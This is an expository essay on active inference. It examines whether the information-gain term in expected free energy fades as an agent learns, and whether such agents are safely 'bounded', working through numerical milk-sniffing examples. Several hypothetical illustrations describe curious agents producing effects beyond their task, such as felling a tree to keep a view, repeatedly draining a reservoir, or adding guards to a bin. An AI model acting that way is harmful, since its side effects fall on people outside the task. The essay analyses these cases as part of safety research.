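# Does Curiosity Run Out? Information Gain in Expected Free Energy and the Claim That Active Inference Agents Are Bounded

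## What expected free energy rewards, and three meanings of "bounded"

Active inference is a theory in which perception and action both come from probabilistic inference. An agent has a model of how its observations arise, and uses it both to work out what is going on around it and to decide what to do. The theory grew out of the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and researchers now apply it in neuroscience, psychology, robotics and machine learning. The agent gives each course of action it considers a score called expected free energy, and favours those with low scores. The score is lower if the agent expects the action to lead to outcomes it prefers, or expects to learn something from it.

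Some advocates hope that active inference agents will be safer than agents that pursue reward endlessly, because an active inference agent can settle once it reaches the outcomes it prefers. Whether it does settle depends partly on the reward for learning, which might fade once the agent knows its surroundings, or might keep it observing, experimenting and rearranging things.

### The parts of the model

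Suppose a person wants milk on their cereal but cannot tell by looking at the carton whether the milk is fresh or sour. The condition of the milk is a *hidden state*. Its smell is an *observation*, which the state causes and the person senses. The person's model contains the probability of each smell for each condition, and how milk changes from one day to the next. A *policy* is a sequence of actions that the agent considers taking, such as sniffing and then pouring, or pouring straight away.

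*Prior preferences* are a probability distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes the agent seeks, so a person who wants fresh milk is modelled as having a high prior probability of tasting it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains the idea with body temperature. A creature whose preferences put nearly all their probability on 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. "Surprise" here means the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, warn that active inference takes the word further from its ordinary meaning, so that a surprising outcome is both unexpected and unwanted.

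Economists would write the same person's wishes as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Levine points out that any bounded utility on observations is the logarithm of some preference distribution plus a constant. Taking the exponential of each utility and rescaling the results to sum to one gives that distribution.

### One score in two forms

Consider a single step into the future. Write q(s) for the agent's beliefs about the hidden state if it follows a given policy, p(o|s) for the chance of each observation given the state, q(o) for the observations the agent therefore predicts, and c(o) for its preferences. The expected free energy G of the policy is

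G = − information gain − pragmatic value

*Information gain*, also called epistemic value, is how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about the state, averaged over the observations it might make. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this change. It quantifies the mismatch between two probability distributions, and is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. *Pragmatic value* is the expected log probability of the outcome under the preferences, or the average of ln c(o). Both are measured in *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

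The same score has a second common form:

G = risk + ambiguity

*Risk* is the divergence between the observations the agent predicts, q(o), and those it prefers, c(o). *Ambiguity* is how noisy the observation would be even if the agent knew the true state. It equals the entropy of p(o|s) averaged over the agent's beliefs about the state, where entropy, written H, measures the uncertainty in a distribution.

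Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives a short proof that the two forms agree. In outline:

Information gain = H[q(o)] − ambiguity

Risk = − H[q(o)] − pragmatic value

Risk + ambiguity = − (H[q(o)] − ambiguity) − pragmatic value = − information gain − pragmatic value

What an agent can expect to learn equals its uncertainty about the coming observation minus the part of that uncertainty due to noise. This equality holds when the agent updates its beliefs exactly, by Bayes's rule. When its beliefs are approximate, the two forms can give different answers. Researchers also disagree about where the score comes from. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) responds to that dispute and tries to derive four formulations from one root definition.

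The person at the fridge thinks the milk is equally likely to be fresh or sour, and can check by sniffing it or reading the date stamp. A sniff gives the right answer nine times in ten. The stamp is so smudged that the person reads it as in date half the time, whether the milk is fresh or sour. Either check gives a good sign or a bad sign, and the person's preferences assign probability 0.8 to a good sign and 0.2 to a bad one.

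| Check | Information gain | Pragmatic value | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sniff the milk | 0.368 | −0.916 | 0.223 | 0.325 | 0.548 |
| Read the stamp | 0 | −0.916 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |

Before either check, good and bad signs are equally likely, so the entropy of the predicted observation is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The sniff's one-in-ten error rate accounts for 0.325 of that, which leaves 0.368 of information gain. The pragmatic value is ½ ln 0.8 + ½ ln 0.2 = −0.916. Adding the two and changing the sign gives an expected free energy of 0.548. Risk plus ambiguity gives the same result, since the risk is ½ ln(0.5/0.8) + ½ ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 and the ambiguity is 0.325. For the stamp, all 0.693 nats are noise, so the information gain is zero.

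The two checks are expected to give equally pleasant signs, so the whole gap between their scores, 0.368 nats, is information gain. Under the usual rule for choosing, which *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) sets out step by step, the score is divided by a temperature, and a policy's probability is proportional to the exponential of minus the result. At a temperature of one, the person sniffs only 59 times in 100 and squints at the stamp the other 41.

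Expected free energy adds learning and preferred outcomes together in the same unit, so an agent will give up some of one to gain more of the other. For example, it will give up 0.3 nats of pragmatic value to learn 0.4 nats. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) cautions in a derivation that lowering the score only "tends to" improve both terms, because an improvement in either may come at the expense of the other.

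### Learning and noise

An observation can be unpredictable because the agent does not know the state of the world, or because the channel is noisy. Only ignorance of the state counts towards information gain. Channel noise is ambiguity, and more observations through a fixed channel do not remove it.

Suppose the person sniffs and gets a good sign. The probability that the milk is fresh rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the expected information gain from a second sniff is 0.146 nats if its errors are independent of the first's. After a second good sign, the expected gain from a third sniff is 0.021 nats. The ambiguity of a sniff stays at 0.325 nats because the nose is no more accurate than before. If the second sniff had given a bad sign, the probability would have returned to 0.5 and the expected gain from a third sniff to 0.368 nats, so information gain can rise again during a run.

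*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes a gambling game with the same pattern. One arm of a slot machine adds to the player's winnings and another subtracts from them. The player does not know which is which and cannot switch after choosing either one. A middle arm pays nothing but reveals which arm is the good one. An agent that minimises expected free energy goes to the middle arm, and once it has that information, it has no further reason to go back.

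They also claim that the game confounds agents that follow ordinary Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. That is true for an agent that fixes all its moves in advance, but an agent that plans to act on what it finds out would also go to the middle arm, since knowing which arm is good wins money. As Levine explains, a utility maximiser values information as a means to its goals, which it works out by planning, while an active inference agent values information directly, one step ahead, as a substitute for that planning that takes less computation. Deleting the information term would therefore not end information-seeking, because a competent planner would still look things up when the answer served its goals.

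A source of noise that the agent fully understands offers it no information gain. Radio static is unpredictable, but a listener who knows it is static learns nothing by continuing to listen. This result depends on where the model puts the randomness. If an agent watches repeated tosses of a fair coin and its model treats heads and tails as observation noise, it gains no information from any toss. If its model instead treats the side the coin landed on as a hidden state, it gains 0.693 nats from each of the same tosses, for as long as they continue.

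The size of the information gain also matters less than how it varies between policies. In Corva's smallest example, an agent's belief about its position has a variance of 2, and its sensor gets noisier farther from the origin. If the agent stays where it is, the noise variance is 1 and the next reading gives an information gain of ½ ln 3, about 0.55 nats. If it moves two units away, the noise variance is 5 and the gain is ½ ln(7/5), about 0.17 nats. If the sensor were equally noisy everywhere, both actions would give the same information gain, so the agent would still learn, but the term would not affect which action it chose.

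Reducing ambiguity and gaining information often lead an agent to the same place. In the foraging task of *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which measures risk over states instead of observations, observations are informative only at a food source. Minimising ambiguity therefore draws the agent to the food, where it can best resolve its uncertainty about the hidden state. Once an agent has resolved that uncertainty, a clear sensor still has low ambiguity but provides no new information.

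### State, parameter and model information gain

So far, the uncertainty has been about the present situation, such as the state of this carton or this slot machine. *State information gain* is the expected change in beliefs about that situation. An agent may also be unsure of the fixed regularities of its world, such as how reliably sour milk smells sour. *Parameter information gain* is the expected change in its beliefs about those regularities. *Model information gain* concerns which of several models is true. For example, milk might sour because it ages or because someone leaves the fridge door open at night, and some observations would distinguish these explanations better than others.

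*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) calls state information gain salience and parameter information gain novelty, and adds the model term to the score. Its agents learn regularities by keeping *Dirichlet counts*, running tallies of how often a state and an outcome have occurred together. The tallies determine both the agent's estimate and how sure it is. For example, suppose two agents watch a coin of unknown bias, one with a tally of 1 head and 1 tail, the other with 50 of each. Both predict heads with probability one half, so an observer who saw only their predictions could not tell which agent was curious. Both also face 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the next toss. Information about the bias makes up 0.193 nats of this for the agent with the short tally but only 0.005 for the other, and the rest is noise.

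Friston and his co-authors illustrate the model term with a puzzle involving three balls. The agent can see a ball's colour only by looking at it, and it has to discover the rule that determines the correct answer. It already knows how the game works and has a set of candidate rules, so it chooses the observations that best distinguish between them. The model term measures information gain only over these candidates, so it falls to zero once the agent has settled on one, even if the true rule was never among them.

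The three terms need not run out at the same time. Someone who knows exactly how sour milk smells still doesn't know whether today's carton is sour. The value of sniffing it also depends on what the person already believes. The same sniff is worth 0.368 nats to someone who thinks the milk is equally likely to be fresh or sour, but 0.021 nats to someone who has already had two signs that it is fresh. Because the mapping from observations to expected free energy changes with the agent's beliefs, the 2025 paper concludes that there is no fixed mapping for the agent to learn.

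### Agents that settle and agents that maximise

The safety case for active inference starts from the preference part of expected free energy. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, describes the drive to minimise surprise as a "natural" form of risk aversion, and contrasts it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent that maximises an imperfect reward may exploit its flaws or explore in unsafe ways. Murray-Smith and colleagues describe goal-directed behaviour as a drive to remain in "comfortable homeostasis". Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, presents a related mathematical idea. If a thing and its environment together have a stationary state that attracts them, the thing looks as if it returns both itself and the environment to preferred states after a disturbance, and restoring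 the environment is a way of acting on it.

But the information term gives even an agent that is warm and fed a reason to act, as long as there is something to find out. Wen lists curiosity as a further benefit, useful for systems that must work in open-ended environments, right after the benefit of seeking a stable and predictable world. According to Sajid and colleagues, an active inference agent with no rewarding outcomes is still driven to build a better model of its world.

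Levine recalls an old objection to theories of this family, that an agent that only tried to make its observations match its predictions would seek out a dark, quiet room and stay there. The standard answers are prior preferences and the information term, so dropping the term removes one of them.

Sajid and her co-authors instead base the contrast with reward maximisation on matching. They argue that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, whereas an active inference agent spends time in states in proportion to their prior probability. They concede that the distinction is in one sense false, since a reward function can be read as a log preference and vice versa. With the same preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, and observations that reveal the state without noise, a policy that is certain to bring a good sign teaches the agent nothing and has an expected free energy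 of −ln 0.8, or 0.223. A policy with an 80 per cent chance of a good sign has a worse pragmatic value, −0.500, but it brings 0.500 nats of information, so its expected free energy is exactly zero. Because the agent minimises expected free energy, it chooses the second policy and accepts a one-in-five chance of the outcome it likes less.

So the matching comes from the information gain. When an active inference agent already knows everything it could learn from the available policies, the score reduces to minus the pragmatic value. As Levine notes, minimising that is ordinary expected-utility maximisation, with the log preference as the utility. If the agent then comes to rest, it does so because its utility has a maximum it can reach. That is a safety property in some settings, but a designer could also give a reinforcement learner a reward with an upper limit.

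### Bounded objective, fading drive, limited effects

People who call active inference agents "bounded" may mean any of three properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A *bounded objective* has a finite best value that the agent can reach. Expected free energy for a single step is often bounded in this sense. If observations come from a finite list of k possibilities, neither risk nor ambiguity can be negative, so the score cannot fall below zero, and one observation can provide at most ln k nats of information. Continuous measurements have no such limit, and the information value of one of Corva's readings grows without limit as the sensor noise shrinks towards zero. An objective with a finite best value is still not bounded if the agent can't reach that value. For example, an agent that wants to be certain of having exactly a hundred paper clips in a bin can never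 be completely certain, but each extra guard on the bin brings it slightly closer.

A *fading drive* is one whose pull on behaviour shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. The pull is how much the drive's contribution differs between policies, so an information gain that is the same for every policy has no pull, however large it is.

An agent has *limited effects* if its actions change little in the world outside its task. This is the property most people care about when they ask whether an agent is safe to leave running, and of the three meanings it is the least closely related to the formulas.

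An agent can have a bounded objective and lack the other two properties. Suppose an agent watches a traffic light that turns red or green at random every minute, and its score for each minute is how much it learns about the colour. The highest possible score is 0.693 nats, which the agent gets whenever it has a clear view. Because the colour is random again each minute, the agent has as much incentive to look after a year as on the first day. If a tree grows across the view, the agent can restore its score by felling the tree.

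An agent's drive to learn can fade without limiting the total it learns or its effect on the world. Suppose an agent wants to know the capacity of a reservoir, which it measures by draining the reservoir through a meter. Its objective is the total information it gains over its lifetime. If its initial uncertainty and the meter's error are both Gaussian with the same variance, the first reading yields 0.35 nats and the hundredth 0.005. By then the drive has almost gone, but the agent has emptied the reservoir a hundred times, and its total gain after n readings, ½ ln(n + 1), grows without limit.

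An agent can likewise have limited effects without being bounded in the other two senses. Suppose a program on a sealed computer earns a point for each new digit of pi it computes. Its score has no maximum, and its incentive to compute the next digit never weakens. Its only effect outside the machine is the electricity it uses, but that is only because the computer is sealed.

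## Where the information term comes from, and which versions keep it

Researchers disagree about whether active inference requires curiosity or only allows it. If the information term is a design choice, a designer can turn it down or leave it out. But if it follows from a first principle, removing it means leaving the theory, so anyone who expects these agents to settle has to show that the term fades by itself.

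Friston's free energy principle holds that any living thing that persists behaves as if it were keeping its observations unsurprising. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate, so an agent minimises *variational free energy* instead. This quantity is never lower than the surprise, and equals it when the agent updates its beliefs exactly.

### Belief change as a cost and as a benefit

Variational free energy scores an agent's beliefs about an observation that has already arrived:

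Variational free energy = complexity − accuracy

*Complexity* is the divergence between the agent's new beliefs and its old ones. *Accuracy* is the average log probability of the observation under the new beliefs. Suppose the person at the fridge is undecided, sniffs the milk and gets a good sign. Their belief that it is fresh rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives a complexity of 0.368 nats and an accuracy of −0.325. The free energy is 0.693 nats, which is the surprise of an event with probability one half.

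Before the sniff, the same 0.368 nats lower the expected free energy of sniffing. A change of belief therefore raises free energy when the agent interprets an observation, but lowers expected free energy when the agent decides whether to make one.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, ask where the change of sign comes from. The usual justification is a reductio ad absurdum. An agent that minimises free energy must expect its future actions to do the same, since otherwise it would choose actions that break the principle. Millidge et al. reply that more than one quantity could count as the free energy of a future. They argue that the most natural one, which they call the *free energy of the future*, keeps the terms of variational free energy and averages them over the observations the agent predicts.

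Write p̃(o,s) for the agent's model of observations and states with its preferences built in, q(s) for its beliefs before the observation and q(s|o) for its beliefs afterwards. Then:

Free energy of the future = average of [ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o,s)]

Expected free energy = average of [ln q(s) − ln p̃(o,s)]

Expected free energy and the free energy of the future differ only in their first term. Subtracting expected free energy from the free energy of the future leaves the average of ln q(s|o) − ln q(s), which is the information gain. Expected free energy is therefore the free energy of the future minus information gain, so Millidge and his co-authors conclude that the curiosity is "present by construction". They add that the free energy of the future is an upper limit on expected surprise, just as variational free energy is an upper limit on surprise, whereas expected free energy is normally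 a lower limit. Minimizing expected free energy therefore need not reduce expected surprise.

They also claim that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible. That depends on how the preferences enter the model, and their comparison writes the model one way for one score and another way for the other. With the preferences of 0.8 for a good sign and 0.2 for a bad one, the two choices give these scores for the sniff and the smudged date stamp:

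| Model with preferences built in | Free energy of the future: sniff | Stamp | Expected free energy: sniff | Stamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred signs × beliefs after the check | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.548 | 0.916 |
| Preferred signs × beliefs before the check | 1.284 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 |

The free energy of the future never rewards information. It is indifferent to information in the first row and penalises it in the second, so there the agent would rather read a stamp that tells it nothing. Expected free energy rewards information only in the first row, which is the standard form. The agent's curiosity therefore depends on two choices, one about the first term and one about the model, and neither obviously follows from the free energy principle.

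### An alternative whose information term cancels

Millidge and colleagues do not want to lose exploration, so they propose another objective, the *free energy of the expected future*. It is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers, taken over observations and states together. They split it into two parts:

Free energy of the expected future = average divergence of p(o|s) from c(o) − information gain

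The second part is the information term of expected free energy, so they expect agents with the two objectives to explore identically. They prefer the new objective because it has a plain meaning (the agent acts to make the world match its wishes) and because it becomes variational free energy again once an observation arrives, which lets one formula serve for both perception and planning.

But the first part includes a reward for noise, which Millidge and his co-authors describe as an additional exploratory term that sends the agent towards states where it is less sure what it will observe. This reward equals the ambiguity, and ambiguity plus information gain is the entropy of the predicted observation. The whole objective therefore reduces to the risk over observations, which is 0.223 nats for both the sniff and the stamp. The formula still contains an information term, but the agent gets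 as much credit for the stamp's noise as for the sniff's information, so it has no reason to choose the informative check, as the term was meant to make it do.

The argument by Millidge and his co-authors does not count against using expected free energy as an objective. They also leave open that a derivation in continuous time, the setting in which the free energy principle was first developed, might supply the missing foundation.

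### Four formulations and the attempt at a physical derivation

Champion and colleagues set out four formulas that the literature treats as the same score:

1. minus information gain, minus pragmatic value
2. risk over observations, plus ambiguity
3. risk over states, plus ambiguity
4. minus the entropy of the predicted states, plus an "expected energy" that is high for unwanted or noisy states

They prove that the first two are equal, that the last two are equal, and that the first pair can never exceed the second. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences and predictions share one account of how states cause observations. The gap between the pairs is the average divergence between the beliefs the agent would hold after an observation and the beliefs its preferences would imply after the same observation.

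This creates a dilemma about which formula to take as the definition. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's 2022 textbook derives risk over states plus ambiguity from the assumption that an agent reaches its preferred distribution of states. The information-gain formula does not follow from that assumption, because it is only a lower bound on risk over states plus ambiguity. If a theorist starts from risk over observations instead, all four formulas follow, including the information-gain one, but Champion and his co-authors know of no rigorous derivation of that starting point.

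The second pair is only an upper limit on the first, so an agent that minimizes it may not pick the action with the lowest true score. The last part of this section gives a case in which the two versions pick opposite actions.

Champion and his co-authors also found that some preferences over observations match no preferences over states. In their example, each of two states produces its own observation with probability 0.6 and the other state's observation with probability 0.4. An agent that wants the first observation with probability 0.8 would have to want the first state with probability 2 and the second with probability −1. Matching preferences over states exist only when the agent wants the first observation with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent with preferences over observations alone can still plan, but its designer can't assume that an equivalent agent with preferences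 over states exists.

Friston and several co-authors offered a defence from physics in 2023. As Champion and colleagues recount it, the defence starts with the probabilities of the different paths a random dynamical system might take and identifies a class of "conservative" systems for which the formulas agree. In these systems, random fluctuations are negligible and the system senses its surroundings almost without noise. Each state then produces its own distinct observation, ambiguity is zero, and risk over states equals risk over observations.

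Friston and his co-authors accept that the ambiguity term is redundant for such systems. They keep it in applications so that an agent with noisy senses will seek out unambiguous situations and come to behave like a conservative one. That is a reasonable engineering motive, but it means that the derivation covers only agents without noisy senses, and someone has to add the term for the rest. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) raises a similar doubt about the physical route, which assumes that an agent's future actions and observations have matching entropy. It is an open question whether real environments satisfy this assumption.

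### Curiosity as a prior

Since 2025 a group around Bert de Vries at Eindhoven University of Technology has tried to reconcile planning with variational free energy by keeping the objective and changing the model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) adds three "epistemic priors" to the agent's model of the future. One favours plans that keep many future states open, another favours states with clear observations, and the third favours observations that would inform the agent about the world's fixed regularities. The paper proves that, with these priors, the variational free energy of the whole model equals the average expected free energy of the plans plus a complexity cost, so an agent that only performs variational inference will also seek information when it plans.

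The algebra shows that curiosity is compatible with the free energy principle, but not that the principle requires it, because the authors chose the priors to produce this result. These priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs that inference is supposed to produce, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference begins.

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, remove the circularity by rewriting the priors as explicit entropy terms added to the objective. Without those terms, the agent performs KL control, an established method that steers the predicted future towards the preferred one and places no separate value on information. They write that what is specific to active inference lies "entirely" in the choice of entropy terms. They also show that curiosity is not enough for good planning. Plain inference about how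 a goal came to be achieved tends to treat lucky outcomes as likely, so a planner needs a further correction to stop it relying on chance events it cannot control.

The details of the priors also matter. In the 2025 theorem, ambiguity includes the agent's uncertainty about the fixed regularities. In the peer-reviewed version with the same title, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) define ambiguity as the noise that would remain if the agent knew those regularities. Of the two coins from the previous section, the unfamiliar one has a tally of 1 head and 1 tail, and the familiar one has 50 of each. Under the 2025 definition, ambiguity minus parameter information gain is 0.500 nats for the unfamiliar coin and 0.688 for the familiar one, an advantage of 0.188 for the unfamiliar coin. Under the 2026 definition, the scores are 0.307 and 0.683, so the advantage doubles to 0.376, even though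 both quantities are called expected free energy.

The most recent paper, *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), uses one prior that rewards learning how states produce observations and another that rewards learning how actions change states, so a designer could include either without the other.

On present evidence, the information term is a design choice that fits the theory well. An agent without it still perceives and acts by probabilistic inference. How much it loses depends on what the term is for.

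### Information as a means and as an end

Wei takes expected free energy as given and compares the resulting agent with one that plans perfectly for reward. The comparison is based on the *value of information*, a decision theory term for how much better a person can expect to do by observing before choosing.

Suppose fresh milk on cereal is worth 1, sour milk is worth −1 and dry cereal is worth 0. Someone who thinks the milk is equally likely to be fresh or sour, and cannot check, expects 0 whether they pour it or not. If they can sniff the milk first, they pour it when it smells fresh, which is worth 0.8 on average, and eat the cereal dry when it smells sour, which is worth 0. Each smell is equally likely, so the sniff is worth 0.4.

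Now suppose the person has had one good sign and has time for one more sniff before breakfast. Pouring straight away is worth 0.8. A second good sign would support pouring, and a bad sign would bring the belief back to one half, where pouring is no worse than eating the cereal dry. The second sniff is worth nothing because neither result would make another option better than pouring, yet its information gain is still 0.146 nats.

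A perfect planner calculates these values by considering each possible observation and its best response to it. The standard active inference planner predicts the states it will pass through over several steps, but does not account for revising its plan in response to what it observes along the way. Wei calls this open-loop planning. Without an information term, an open-loop planner would undervalue gathering information, and Wei, like Levine, treats the term as a substitute for planning how to respond to future observations.

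His main theorem sets an upper limit on how far each planner falls short of the perfect one. The limit is lower for the planner with the information term, by an amount proportional to the average information gain. This gives only modest support, because reducing the upper limit does not prove that the shortfall itself is smaller. The reduction also matters less over longer planning horizons, because it grows in proportion to the horizon while the part of the limit due to information grows with the horizon's square. With a discount factor of 0.99 (a horizon of about a hundred steps) and preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, the reduction is about 0.6 per cent of that part.

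The theorem also assumes an information gain of at least 2 nats at every step, which requires at least eight possible observations. In the milk example, the gain never exceeds 0.693 nats. As an agent's curiosity fades, its information gain eventually falls below 2 nats, although Wei notes that the planners then differ very little because there is little left to learn.

If the information term is only a stand-in, a planner that imagines how it will respond to what it learns should not need it. The "sophisticated" version of active inference, discussed in the previous section's gambling game, plans this way but keeps the term. Wei observes that its preference part already matches the perfect planner and that the extra term breaks the match. The agent's plans already account for the usefulness of information, and the term adds a bonus on top.

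Wei also proves that the information bonus is highest when the agent is unsure. For a reward maximiser, by contrast, the value of a situation tends to rise as its beliefs become more certain, because it can then choose better. The bonus therefore rewards the agent for *becoming* certain, which requires it to be uncertain first. Wei contrasts this with "active sensing", which rewards the agent for *being* certain, so an agent that already knows the answer gets the full reward.

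Friston and his co-authors accept the bonus as part of the aim. They say expected free energy gives behaviour that is optimal both in the sense of decision theory, which is about getting good outcomes, and in the sense of experimental design, which is about learning as much as possible. On this view, the second sniff is worth something because the person learns from it, whatever they then pour. Wei grants that "Bayes optimal" could have this wider meaning.

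The two readings share a formula but lead to different designs. Someone who sees information as a means should drop the term once the planner is good enough, and should regard any leftover curiosity as a defect. Someone who sees it as an end would be changing the agent's goals by dropping it. An agent that values information as a means stops looking when no observation it can spare the resources for would improve its choices, while one that values it as an end continues until there is nothing left to learn.

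Designers can move between the two by sharpening the preferences. If the preferences are proportional to the exponential of λ times a reward, minimising expected free energy is equivalent to maximising reward plus 1/λ times the information gain. Preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 favour the good sign by four to one. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increases that ratio to about a million to one and cuts the relative weight of information gain to a tenth. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that, with infinitely sharp preferences and exact inference, the standard planner maximises reward one step ahead but not further, while the sophisticated planner does so over any finite horizon.

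Sharper preferences do not remove curiosity when the available actions have equally good expected outcomes. The sniff and the stamp are equally likely to give a good sign, so the agent favours the sniff by 0.368 nats whatever the value of λ. An agent with strong preferences would therefore still explore when idle.

### When the agent knows the state but still dislikes noise

Whether curiosity fades also depends on whether the preferences are over observations or over states. De Vries and colleagues treat the two versions as distinct cost functions, and a worked example supports them, although Millidge and colleagues call the versions mathematically equivalent in a footnote.

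The person now has two kitchens. A sniff is right 95% of the time in the clean one and 80% of the time in the other, where someone is frying onions. The person likes the kitchens equally and gives fresh milk a preferred probability of 0.9. These preferences over states imply a preferred probability of exactly 0.8 for a good sign, so both versions of the score describe the same preferences. The person already knows whether the milk is fresh, so a sniff in either kitchen has an information gain of zero.

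As the previous section showed, when preferences are over observations, the score of an agent with nothing to learn is minus the pragmatic value, because the entropy inside the risk cancels the ambiguity. For fresh milk in the onion kitchen, the risk is zero, because the person predicts exactly the mixture of signs they prefer, and the ambiguity is 0.500. In the clean kitchen, the risk is 0.094 and the ambiguity is 0.199, for a total of 0.292 when added before rounding. The clean kitchen scores better only because good signs are more common there.

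With preferences over states, risk depends on the milk and the kitchen but not on the smell. Nothing in the risk cancels the ambiguity, so the ambiguity stays in the score.

| Preferences over | Milk known to be | Clean kitchen | Onion kitchen | Better kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Fresh | 0.292 | 0.500 | Clean, by 0.208 |
| Observations | Sour | 1.540 | 1.332 | Onion, by 0.208 |
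| States | Fresh | 0.997 | 1.299 | Clean, by 0.302 |
| States | Sour | 3.194 | 3.496 | Clean, by 0.302 |

When the milk is sour, the two versions choose different kitchens. The agent with preferences over observations goes to the onion kitchen, where it is more likely to smell what it prefers. The agent with preferences over states favors the clean kitchen by 0.302 nats, whatever the condition of the milk. This margin is the difference in noise between the kitchens, and learning about the milk does not reduce it.

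An agent with preferences over states favours the sniff over the stamp by 0.368 nats, the difference between their ambiguities, whether it is undecided about the milk or certain that it is fresh. Once certain, it has nothing to find out and sniffs because it favours clear signals, though an observer might take repeated sniffing for curiosity. The Eindhoven group's score also combines risk over states with ambiguity, and it adds a separate reward for parameter learning. That reward fades as the tallies grow, but the penalty for ambiguity remains.

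In the previous section's terms, this agent can have a bounded objective and a drive that does not fade. If the set of possible observations is finite, ambiguity cannot fall below zero, so an agent that reaches zero has nothing more to gain. Until then, it has a constant incentive to move somewhere less ambiguous or, if it can, to make its surroundings less ambiguous.

Ambiguity has no lower bound when measurements are continuous. If a sensor has Gaussian noise, every halving of the noise's standard deviation lowers the ambiguity by the same 0.693 nats. If the agent has preferences over observations, the incentive to reduce the noise shrinks with each halving. Suppose the agent wants readings spread around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, and the sensor's noise starts at that level. The first halving is worth 0.375 nats, the second 0.094 and the third 0.023.

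## Proofs for a world that stays the same

The simplest argument that curiosity runs out needs only a fixed unknown and the definition of information gain. An agent starts with some uncertainty, observations reduce it on average, and an unchanging world adds no new uncertainty.

### A limit on the total

Suppose an agent is uncertain about something that does not change, such as whether a particular carton of milk is sour. H₀ is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about it, and H₁, H₂ and so on are the entropies after each observation.

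1. The expected information gain from an observation equals the expected fall in entropy. For the opening observation this is H₀ minus the average of H₁, for the next it is the average of H₁ minus the average of H₂, and so on.
2. In the sum of T such gains, every entropy between H₀ and H_T appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels.
3. What remains is H₀ minus the average of H_T. The entropy of a distribution over separate possibilities is never negative, so the total cannot exceed H₀.

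*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) derives step 1 for a learner that updates its beliefs exactly. *VIME* (2016), an early method for making reinforcement learners curious, adds up the same gains along a trajectory and gives them to the agent as reward.

The undecided person at the fridge starts with 0.693 nats of uncertainty. Before any sniffing, the expected information gain is 0.368 nats from the first sniff, 0.146 from the second and 0.083 from the third, or about 0.6 in all. All later sniffs together can add less than 0.1 nats on average. At most 69 sniffs can have an expected gain of 0.01 nats or more, because 70 would add up to at least 0.7 nats, which is more than the initial uncertainty.

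These averages are over the observations the agent predicts, but a badly mistaken agent may observe something else. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, prove a similar result for the observations that actually occur. Their agent, Inq, considers every world that a computer program could generate, and its initial beliefs favour short programs. Its chance of exploring is proportional, up to a cap, to the information it expects to gain. If the true world is one of those it considers, that chance goes to zero with probability one. Inq considers infinitely many worlds, but the result holds because its initial beliefs have finite entropy. The world can keep changing, as long as one fixed program generates the changes. The limit does not apply if the world changes in ways that keep adding entropy, or if the agent's model keeps admitting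 new hypotheses.

The limit does not determine when the gains come. An agent that spends ten years on other tasks is as curious about an unopened box at the end as at the start. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves that the gain at step N is below the average gain up to N, using the fact that extra data never make the same experiment more informative on average. But what an agent learns can let it switch to a better experiment. Suppose one of ten drawers holds a card with a random number from 1 to 1,000, and a label on the desk gives the right drawer. Reading the label has an expected gain of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, while opening a drawer at random has an expected gain of only 1.0. So the agent reads the label first, and opening the right drawer then has an expected gain of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The agent's curiosity has tripled although the world has not changed,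 and the total gain of 9.2 nats equals the entropy it started with.

The cap on each observation from the opening section also limits how fast the agent can learn. An observation with k possible outcomes provides at most ln k nats, the largest entropy a prediction can have. Suppose a gas leak is equally likely to be in any of 400 grid squares. The initial entropy is ln 400, or 5.99 nats, which is the most the agent can learn in total. A detector that only beeps or stays silent provides at most 0.693 nats per reading, so the agent needs at least nine readings to be sure of finding the leak.

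### Tallies and other continuous unknowns

The limit on total information gain does not apply to a coin's bias, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Each additional decimal place takes more information to specify, so the entropy of a continuous distribution has no lower bound. The gain from each toss still shrinks, at a rate that follows from the Dirichlet counts.

Suppose an observation has K possible outcomes, with tallies a₁ to a_K that add up to a. The agent predicts outcome i with probability aᵢ/a. Subtracting the expected noise from the entropy of that prediction gives

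Information gain = Σ (aᵢ/a) [ψ(aᵢ + 1) − ln aᵢ] − [ψ(a + 1) − ln a]

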